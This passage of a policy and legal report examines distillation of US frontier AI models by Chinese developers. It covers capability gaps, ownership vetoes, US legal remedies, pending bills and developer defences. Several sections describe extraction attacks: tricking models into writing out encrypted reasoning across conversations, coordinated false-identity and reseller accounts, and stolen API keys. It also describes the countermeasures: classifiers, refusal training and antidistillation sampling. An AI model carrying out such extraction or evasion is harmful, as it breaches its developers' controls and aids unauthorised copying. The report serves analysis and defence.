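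Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

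Computer security, where governments have most reason to worry, is in between. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The House committees say that people can no longer assume a safe six-month gap. They cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months old at the time. The gap has narrowed on that one important skill, but five months is not much less than six. Moonshot was further behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest leading models.

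All these figures use public release dates. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a buyer of the company might gain more time than the gap between public releases.

None of the gaps reflects distillation alone. Epoch AI says a company with less computing power can also keep up by inventing better methods or reproducing those of others. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a company needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not by enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

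The dates also count against copying as the main explanation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so a developer with enough money and chips can evidently follow closely without running the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026. On SCSP's chart, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank to about 3 points in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. If copying were the main influence, the gap should have kept shrinking as copying spread, unless the American developers' growing supply of chips outweighed it. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish its cause.

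Kimi K3 is a good test of the copying explanation, because American security agencies say Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That was enough time to collect answers and do some late fine-tuning, but not much else. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot may have used the data, as the agencies say, and gained little from it.

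### Dependence on a teacher

Someone who buys a developer can use its staff and code to build the next model, whereas a company that relies on copying has to wait for the next release and collect answers again. If the developer closes the company's accounts or stops releasing its best models, the company has only the answers it already collected.

Sources disagree about how much losing access to American models would hurt Chinese developers. Anthropic and the House committees think these developers owe much of their progress to American models, which implies that losing access would slow them considerably. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) treats answers from leading models as a helpful start for training a model to reason, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most,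 because large technology companies have plenty of data of their own.

Lambert explains why the dependence may be shrinking. A competitor's answers mainly supply a model's first examples of a new skill, and the reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model's answers are also often not the best to train on, and those of open-weight models may be easier to learn from, so a company cut off from Claude could use an open-weight model instead.

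If Lambert is right, rivals are catching up mostly through their own work, so copying is less of a threat to an ownership veto, but the veto also does less to hold them back. Copying seriously weakens the veto if Anthropic is right, though the developer can partly prevent it by controlling who uses its models. A government would then have good reason to care who makes that decision.

### The case that the veto is hollow

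A critic of ownership vetoes can accept everything above about directors, factories and headquarters and still argue that the veto fails to serve its purpose. Governments are considering special shares in AI companies because of their technology, which is what distinguishes a frontier developer from a steelmaker. But the developer has to sell access to pay for its research, and rivals then have something comparable within two to ten months. If those rivals publish their weights, no government can get them back.

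The veto also guards against an unlikely event, since a hostile bid for a leading American developer would probably fail without one. The Biden administration blocked the sale of U.S. Steel before the government had any golden share in the company. Meanwhile, competitors send millions of requests a day to developers' models and can use the outputs to copy them. A minister who has secured a veto may believe the technology is safe and neglect this copying.

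This argument is convincing for released models. If a government only wants to stop rivals from acquiring those models' skills, an ownership veto would gain it a few months, and perhaps nothing if a takeover would take longer than copying. For that aim, the fourth premise is close to true.

### The case that it still matters

Copying a model makes a rival stronger, but the developer still has its model, researchers and plans, and its home country can still use them. A rival that buys the developer can also weaken the home country, because it might move the research abroad or refuse to supply the country's army.

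The buyer also gets the means of making later models, including the team that will build them, while a copier has to wait for each one to be released. That advantage matters more than a few months' delay on a single model. It could also grow, because Epoch AI expects AI to speed up research most at companies that can run many copies of the best models, and only an owner can do that with models the developer has not released.

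The owner also decides how hard to fight copying. It can hide reasoning traces, close suspicious accounts and reserve the best model for selected customers, but these measures cost money and annoy honest customers. A hostile owner could drop them, or quietly give a company in its own country unlimited access, so that the company no longer needed fake accounts to copy the model.

A government worried about copying has another reason to care about who owns AI developers. If developers respond to copying by keeping more of their best work private, rivals will have to buy the company, hire its staff or steal its files to get that work. An ownership veto lets the government block a purchase.

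## Laws that act on the copier

An ownership veto lets a government block the sale of a developer or its assets. A company that copies a model through its answers needs no such sale, so anyone who wants to stop it has to act against the company itself. In the United States, home to most of the developers whose models were allegedly copied, a developer can sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets or computer fraud. The government can restrict exports to the copying company or impose sanctions on it. A minister can veto a sale before anything changes hands, but these measures usually come late. A court, for example, may not hear about distillation until the student model is on the market.

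### Terms of use

A developer's terms of use usually forbid customers from training competing models, so breach of contract looks like the simplest claim. The developer must prove that the copying company agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss the court can measure.

The developer can easily prove that a company agreed to its terms if the company opened an account in its own name. If the company used a false name, the developer must first show who was behind the account. A company that bought recorded conversations from a data seller may never have agreed to the terms. In that case, the developer could sue whoever broke them, or argue that the buyer knowingly encouraged the breach, which is harder to prove.

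The developer's loss is difficult to measure because the copying company paid for the answers, at least when it used its own money. The harm is the business that the developer later loses to the student model. To claim for that lost business, the developer must show how much of the student's success came from distillation and how much came from the student's own base model and reinforcement learning.

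*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) raises more basic doubts about these terms. A licence normally permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright protects neither a model's weights nor most of its outputs, so it is unclear what the developer is licensing. If so, the terms rest on contract law alone. In the United States, contract law is mainly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

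Copyright law can override a claim for breach of contract, as happened in a dispute over song lyrics. The website Genius displayed lyrics that it didn't own, under terms that forbade commercial copying. It suspected Google of copying them, so it hid a Morse code message in the pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius sued for breach of contract and lost in 2022, when a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim. An AI developer suing over uncopyrighted answers would be in a similar position, but the result may depend on where it sues. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM, although the listings had no copyright.

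Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to do worse in court than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts for breaking such terms, but none had sued for money or a court order. Henderson and Lemley also see good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, because they discourage honest research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where Congress created none. They accept that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent misuse, and would rather legislatures decide which uses to ban. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider going further by voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

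Weak terms are still of some use. They warn customers what the developer objects to and give it grounds for closing an account. They may also name the court that will hear a dispute, which helps the developer against a foreign company.

### Copyright in the answers

To win a copyright claim, a developer must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. It would probably fail to prove ownership, because American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused protection for a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own. The US Copyright Office also says that writing a prompt doesn't generally make someone the author of the result, so an ordinary chatbot answer probably has no copyright owner.

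If a customer gives a model a program to repair, the customer may own the copyright in the parts of the answer that repeat the original code, but that doesn't help the developer. OpenAI's terms also assign to its customers any rights it has in their outputs. A developer with similar terms would be suing over text that has no copyright or whose rights it has already assigned to its customers.

Copyright doesn't protect abilities. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and procedures from protection, so a writer may learn to write detective stories by reading Agatha Christie. Similarly, if a student model learns the teacher's method of solving equations without reproducing the teacher's sentences, it has copied something that copyright doesn't protect.

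On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued a ruling that seemed to help developers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points in court decisions. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a competing search tool on a contractor's memos, many of them based on those summaries. The court ruled that this was not fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

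The facts of the ROSS case look much like distillation, since a competitor used text derived from another company's product to train a substitute for it. But people wrote Westlaw's summaries, and a developer may not own copyright in answers written by its model. ROSS lost on fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement, so the ruling wouldn't help a developer that has no copyright to infringe. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California.

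Copyright law also forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. This rule would not cover the July campaign in which users tricked OpenAI's models into writing out encrypted reasoning if nobody owns a copyright in that reasoning. Henderson and Lemley expect this rule to be of limited use to developers.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer must show that it had valuable information that was not generally known, that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. "Improper means" of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a finished product to find out how it works or how it was made. For example, a carmaker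 may lawfully buy a competitor's car and take it apart.

A model's weights are a clear example of a trade secret, but a company that distils the model obtains only its answers, which the developer has deliberately shown to a customer. Training on those answers resembles reverse engineering, and breaching a contract term that forbids it does not clearly make it theft.

*Compulife v. Newman* is the most useful case for a developer. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance prices, and anyone could get individual quotes free on its website. Its competitors hired someone to write a program that requested a quote for every possible type of customer in one New York zip code and one Florida zip code. The program collected more than 43 million quotes. The trial court rejected the trade-secret claim, partly because the quotes were public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals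 court, disagreed. It said that requesting quotes by hand would have been lawful, but that collecting so many by machine could still be improper. The trial court then found for Compulife on trade secrets, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that finding in 2024.

The Compulife case helps a developer answer the argument that outputs can't involve a secret because any customer can see them. But the comparison is imperfect. Compulife's secret was a database, and each quote came from it, so competitors who collected enough quotes had a large part of the secret. A model has no fixed list of answers, so even millions of exchanges don't add up to any particular share of the model.

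A developer would have a stronger trade-secret claim against someone who extracted hidden reasoning traces than against someone who saved the answers that every customer sees. Developers encrypt or summarise the traces, which is a reasonable step to keep them secret, and a company that extracts them by a trick has done more than inspect a product it bought. The developer could also show that the traces are valuable, since Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model with only a small set of them.

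### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under it, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. An investigation by a few security engineers would soon cost that much, so the dispute would be about whether the copier's access was authorised.

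*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made it harder to prove that someone exceeded their authorised access to a computer. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to open the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. A customer with a valid account who breaks the terms of service by training a model on the answers is in much the same position, and probably isn't hacking, though they may be in breach of contract.

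Copying a model through its outputs can become hacking if the developer bans the customer and the customer comes back. Power Ventures, a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address. It switched addresses to get around the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself make Power liable for hacking, but that continuing after the letter did. A developer that identifies a company behind a group of accounts would therefore do well to send the company such a letter as well as close the accounts.

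Stolen API keys are the clearest case, because the thief never had permission to use them. Accounts under false names are harder to classify, because the developer did open them, but for someone who doesn't exist. Prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging the copying company's staff or resellers with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception. They would then have to show that access to a model's answers is property.

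| Claim | What the developer must prove | Where the claim is strongest | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Agreement, breach and a measurable loss | The company accepted the terms in its own name | It bought recorded conversations, or copyright law overrides the terms |
| Copyright | Ownership and copying of protected expression | The company copied text written by the developer's staff | The text has no human author, or the customer owns it |
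| Trade secrets | A protected secret and wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure | The company extracted hidden reasoning by deception | It saved ordinary, visible answers |
| Computer fraud | Unauthorised access and a loss of at least $5,000 | It used stolen keys or returned after a ban | It misused a valid account |

### Suing a company abroad

The companies accused in 2026 are Chinese, which creates problems at every stage of a lawsuit. An American court must first have jurisdiction over the defendant. This is fairly simple to establish if the company accepted terms naming a California court. If it didn't, its millions of requests to American servers might be enough. The developer must then serve the legal papers in China through official channels.

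Getting evidence is harder. To prove what the company did with the answers, the developer would ask the court to order the company to hand over its training data. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without government approval. An American judge may hold a refusal against the company, but the developer would still lack the evidence it needs to calculate its loss.

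A developer that wins in an American court still has to collect the money. Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, so the defendant's property outside China matters most. Alibaba has international business that a claimant could pursue. A smaller Chinese company may have little outside China besides customers, who can download its open-weight models for free.

Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, shows that such a claim can succeed. Hytera hired Motorola engineers who brought thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 an appeals court allowed Motorola to recover trade-secret damages for Hytera's radio sales around the world, because Hytera had promoted the radios in the United States. But Motorola could show the jury the stolen files, and the ruling came seven years after it sued in 2017. After a delay that long, an AI developer's copied model would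 no longer be in use.

### The charge of hypocrisy

AI developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, mostly without asking. They argue that this was fair use, yet they object when others train on their models' answers. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Lemley and Henderson as seeing "a certain hypocrisy" in this. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, notes that it is far from settled who owns the data in AI systems.

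In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Bryan Casey argue that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on databases, whether or not copyright protects the contents. If developers may train on a novelist's work, it is hard to see why a competitor may not train on a model's output, which has no author. A developer can answer that the competitor agreed to terms that forbid it. But websites have terms too, and in 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly collecting users' posts in breach of the site's terms. *Contractual Override* (2025) deals with the general problem of contracts that forbid what copyright's exceptions allow, and points out that Congress made copyright owners' exclusive rights subject to those exceptions.

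Developers can reply that a student model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot seldom replaces a particular novel, though many writers disagree. The Rio Times reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, but that one said such copying will often be illegal. A better reply is that fair use concerns copying and doesn't excuse lying about who you are or paying with a stolen card. Developers' own conduct weakens even this argument. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, which suggests that how a company obtains its training data matters for everyone.

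The objection that the developer itself took other people's work would rarely protect a copying company in court. American judges can refuse an order to a claimant with "unclean hands", but only if the claimant's misconduct is closely related to the claim. A developer's taking of a novelist's book isn't closely related to a competitor's fraud against the developer years later, and the novelist can sue separately.

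The objection is therefore strong against the idea that training on a competitor's answers is itself theft, but weak against claims about fraud or stolen keys. It also does little to answer a government's security concerns, because if a foreign army gains a dangerous skill from a model, the danger is the same however the developer obtained its training data. The objection does give legislators a reason to be careful about writing developers' own rules into law.

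### Export controls

Under US export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to particular countries or companies. "Technology" here means information needed, for example, to develop, produce or use an item. These controls don't depend on who owns an answer or whether anyone broke a contract.

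A company can export technology without shipping anything. Under the regulations, it releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in conversation or in writing. An engineer in Texas who shows the design of a controlled chip to a colleague visiting from abroad may have made an export.

Using a hosted model doesn't normally release the model in this sense, because the customer sees its answers but never the weights or the code. BIS has told cloud companies since 2009 that letting customers use computing capacity is a service, not an export of the software on the server. A particular answer might still contain controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making a restricted component, and sending it abroad could need a licence. But worked solutions to mathematics problems are not controlled, even if someone collects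 a million of them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models to much of the world. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have stopped distillation, because the teacher's weights never leave the server. It would have helped more after a takeover, when a foreign owner might want to move the weights abroad.

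Export controls can also cover remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets chip rental rather than queries to a model, but it could make copying less useful by leaving the copier with less computing power for reinforcement learning. A similar rule for hosted models would require developers to refuse certain customers, but Anthropic already refuses Chinese companies, and they allegedly gained access under false names.

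### The White House memorandum

The White House made its accusation of 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum names no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

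Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the administration's commitments to share information with American developers about distillation campaigns, help developers coordinate with each other, and work with them on defences. The administration also said it would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but none of these commitments imposes a penalty. The day after the administration made them, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese developers, and sent a message to Beijing.

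### The bills in Congress

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republican members of the House, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced on 15 April. The text on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) page defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

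- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid the use of outputs to train or improve another model.

The government may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and coordination, their focus on particular skills, or how their timing fits another model's development schedule. This would spare it the main difficulty OpenAI faced in 2025, when OpenAI could see requests but not training runs. It also increases the risk of a mistake, because a company testing a competitor's model may send many similar questions just before its own release.

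The bill would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify who has carried out such attacks and who has supplied the accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers. The president could then freeze the identified companies' property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing in it. A committee of officials would also vote on whether to restrict exports to some of these companies.

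In the bill as introduced, officials must hold that vote within 210 days of the law's enactment, but it covers only companies they identify over attacks that occur after the 180-day assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about a month of conduct and none of the campaigns of 2025 or 2026. The power to freeze property does not have this gap.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

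The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aims because existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against large, state-linked campaigns. But it argues that the definition is too broad and relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Under the third item above, a customer who uses its real name and pays its bills meets the definition just by breaking the terms.

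Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its answers to train any model, and a Canadian start-up fine-tunes a spam filter on a few thousand of those answers. This fits the bill's definition of an attack. The start-up becomes an "entity of concern", because that term includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they live. The president probably would not freeze its bank account, but a private company would have decided what counts as an attack, using terms that an American court might refuse to enforce. Congress could remove this problem by requiring deception or the circumvention of a control in every case. The definition would still cover most of the conduct alleged in 2026.

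Two other bills would help developers defend themselves rather than punish the companies that copy them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Harrigan fears that Chinese companies could stay 6 to 12 months behind American developers at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the AI market falters.

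The other bill, described in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, would let developers share more information about such threats. They now worry that sharing it could break competition law. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government gives clearer guidance.

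### The Entity List

The government can restrict exports to a company without a new law by adding it to the Entity List, which BIS maintains. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes the usual effect on one recent group of companies. Their suppliers need a licence for everything the export regulations cover, and officials will refuse it by default. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to add.

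*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The grounds for listing DeepSeek were its contributions to China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), so the listing would not have been a penalty for distillation.

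No listing for distillation had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found none as of October. In late November BIS listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it did so because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. That month, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

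Just Security defends leaving such decisions to the president. A threat of sanctions gives the government something to bargain with, and it can drop the threat if the copying stops. The threat works only if the other side believes it. The administration had already shelved more than 100 listings for the sake of relations with China, so a Chinese developer could reasonably expect to be spared again.

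Zhipu's case suggests that a listing wouldn't stop copying. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, before Anthropic accused it of distillation. Anthropic still attributes millions of exchanges to Zhipu in the summer of 2026. A listing restricts exports to a company, but ordinary answers from a hosted model are mostly not controlled exports. A listing can make it harder for a company to get chips for training, but Zhipu has continued to release strong models.

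Freezing a company's property would go further, because Americans could no longer sell it services, including API access. It would also affect more people who had done nothing wrong. Just Security warns of difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and of extra checks for cloud providers. Sanctions on the company that did the copying also wouldn't remove any abilities that other developers had already copied from its open-weight models.

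## Limiting what outputs reveal and who receives them

Lawsuits and sanctions usually come after a copying company has the answers it wanted. The developer can act earlier, because it runs the model and decides who may use it. It can turn customers away, close accounts that seem to be working together, hide the model's reasoning, or alter answers so a student model learns less from them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their new defences greatly reduced how much reasoning copiers could extract. Each company tested its own defences, and the results measure how much data copiers can get, not how capable their student models become.

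### Checking who the customer is

A developer can refuse customers it can't identify or doesn't want. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* reports that the company also tightened its checks on educational and research users.

OpenAI changed its usage policies on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, anyone who runs a service that connects other people directly to OpenAI's models now needs the company's approval. A business that only builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval. The rule should hinder the resellers through which much of the alleged copying took place. The new policies also forbid customers from using the models to write exercises, grade answers or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf.

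A determined copier can get past most identity checks. It can pay real people to open accounts, set up a company with genuine papers, or use a stolen API key whose owner passed every check. The cost per answer depends on how long each account stays open. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to about 25,000 accounts, or roughly 1,150 per account. If the copier pays $50 for each identity, that adds about 4 cents to each exchange, less than the 10 cents that 10,000 tokens would cost at the price assumed earlier. If the developer closes each account after 100 exchanges, the identity adds 50 cents per exchange, five times the price of the tokens. Identity checks therefore work much better when the developer also finds bad accounts quickly.

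### Finding accounts that work together

A developer can rarely detect copying from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations of that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts do suggest copying, so the developer has to compare accounts with each other, using the same clues that help it identify the company behind them.

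OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). These numbers measure how much enforcement OpenAI does, not how well it works. They could rise because OpenAI got better at finding copiers or because there were more of them, and copiers may replace the accounts they lose.

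Developers will find it hard to avoid flagging honest customers, because most customers are honest. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that finds 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 copiers and 999 honest customers. Looking at groups of accounts helps, since a shared payment card or identical timing is much stronger evidence than one odd prompt. But a reseller's accounts may also carry honest customers' requests, and closing those accounts cuts off the honest customers too.

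Detection also takes time. By the time enough requests have arrived to reveal a pattern, the copier already has the answers to them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Because reasoning traces make good training material, developers usually show customers a summary instead of the full trace. They may still send the trace in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can return it with the next request and the model can continue where it stopped. The customer can't read the encrypted text, but the model can, and someone may trick the model into writing it out. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September did this by moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another.

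日本時事新聞 describes several ways OpenAI now defends the traces. The company trains its models to refuse prompts that try to extract hidden reasoning, using past successful attacks as training examples, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what the customer sends. Another checks the model's answers and its instructions to outside software tools, because the model could leak its reasoning in those instructions instead of in its answer. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if someone changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also stops older, less protected models from reading a newer model's traces.

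Anthropic added similar defences in October, including a classifier that works in two stages. The two companies report the following results.

| Company | Before | After | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 54.0% | 0.2% | Average success of test attacks on reasoning from an earlier request |
| OpenAI | 22.9% | 0.9% | Average success of test attacks on reasoning from the current request |
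| Anthropic | Not published | 90 to 99% lower | Reasoning tokens that copiers extracted on Anthropic's own platform |
| Anthropic | Not published | Under 0.1% | Legitimate requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked |

OpenAI's percentages come from tests in which six AI models played the attacker. They saw only what an outside customer would see and changed their methods in response to the replies, which makes this a much better test than a fixed list of known attacks. But the first column is for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the second is for GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new model rather than the new safeguards.

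If attempts succeeded independently at these average rates, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request, up from about two, and about 110 to extract it from the current request, up from about four. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will reuse it until the developer notices. A low average success rate is therefore most useful if the developer also quickly finds and blocks the few tricks that work.

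Anthropic's figure, a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvested, comes from real use instead of a test, and the company calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the company was counting reasoning tokens. The figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, exercises and grades, which are also useful to a copier, or Claude on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would look better if a copier switched to an unknown method.

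Even a 99% reduction can leave a lot of training data. Anthropic attributed an average of 1.6 million exchanges a day to Alibaba between May and July. If every exchange had yielded a full reasoning trace, an assumption that favors the copier, a 90% reduction would have left 160,000 traces a day and a 99% reduction 16,000. Alibaba would then have needed 5 or 50 days, respectively, to collect 800,000 traces, the number of samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Even at the lower rate, it could have collected 1,000 traces, the size of the set Muennighoff and colleagues used, in less than two hours.

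The reduction still matters. An industry brief by the Frontier Model Forum lists the number of outputs, along with computing power, among the things that determine a student's abilities. A copier with fewer traces also has fewer to choose from, and choosing good examples made a large difference in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment. But quantity is a crude measure of impact, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so 99% less data does not necessarily mean 99% less ability. Academic work by Javaheri and colleagues also finds that some defences protect much less once the copier trains the student further.

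### Altering outputs so that they teach less

A developer could instead show the reasoning but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing the teacher model's token probabilities to favour tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

The developer doesn't know what student the copier will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at some task, such as mathematics. It then keeps two copies of the proxy, one normal and one with this damaging change. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the normal copy does, training on that token would tend to push a student towards the damage. The harm score for each possible token is

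Δ = (log *p*_damaged − log *p*_normal) / ε

where ε is the size of the change. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*_teacher / *T* + λΔ)

Here *T* is the temperature, as before, and λ sets how strongly the developer favours harmful tokens. At λ = 0 the teacher behaves normally.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first token, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third. The new probabilities are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the second token is now the most likely instead of the first. One change like this hardly matters to a reader, but a long trace contains thousands of such changes.

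Savani and colleagues tested this on school and competition mathematics, using a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The proxy came from a different model family than the student, so the harm didn't depend on guessing which model the copier would use. They could make the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher still answered 70% of the questions correctly. Raising the temperature alone did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

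Losing accuracy is still a serious drawback in a product that people pay for, and the text also gets worse. One published example is a question about how much a painter earned from selling pictures. At a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, its reasoning repeats the word "fiber", says the model isn't designed to help with painting charges, and then reaches the right answer anyway. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered traces often contain nonsense and loops of repeated words, which makes them statistically distinguishable from normal ones. A copier could use that difference to filter them out. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the traces also sometimes switch language in the middle of an English question. A test that marks only the final answer would miss these problems, because the answer can be right while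 the reasoning is unreadable. The method is also slow, since the proxy has to run alongside the teacher.

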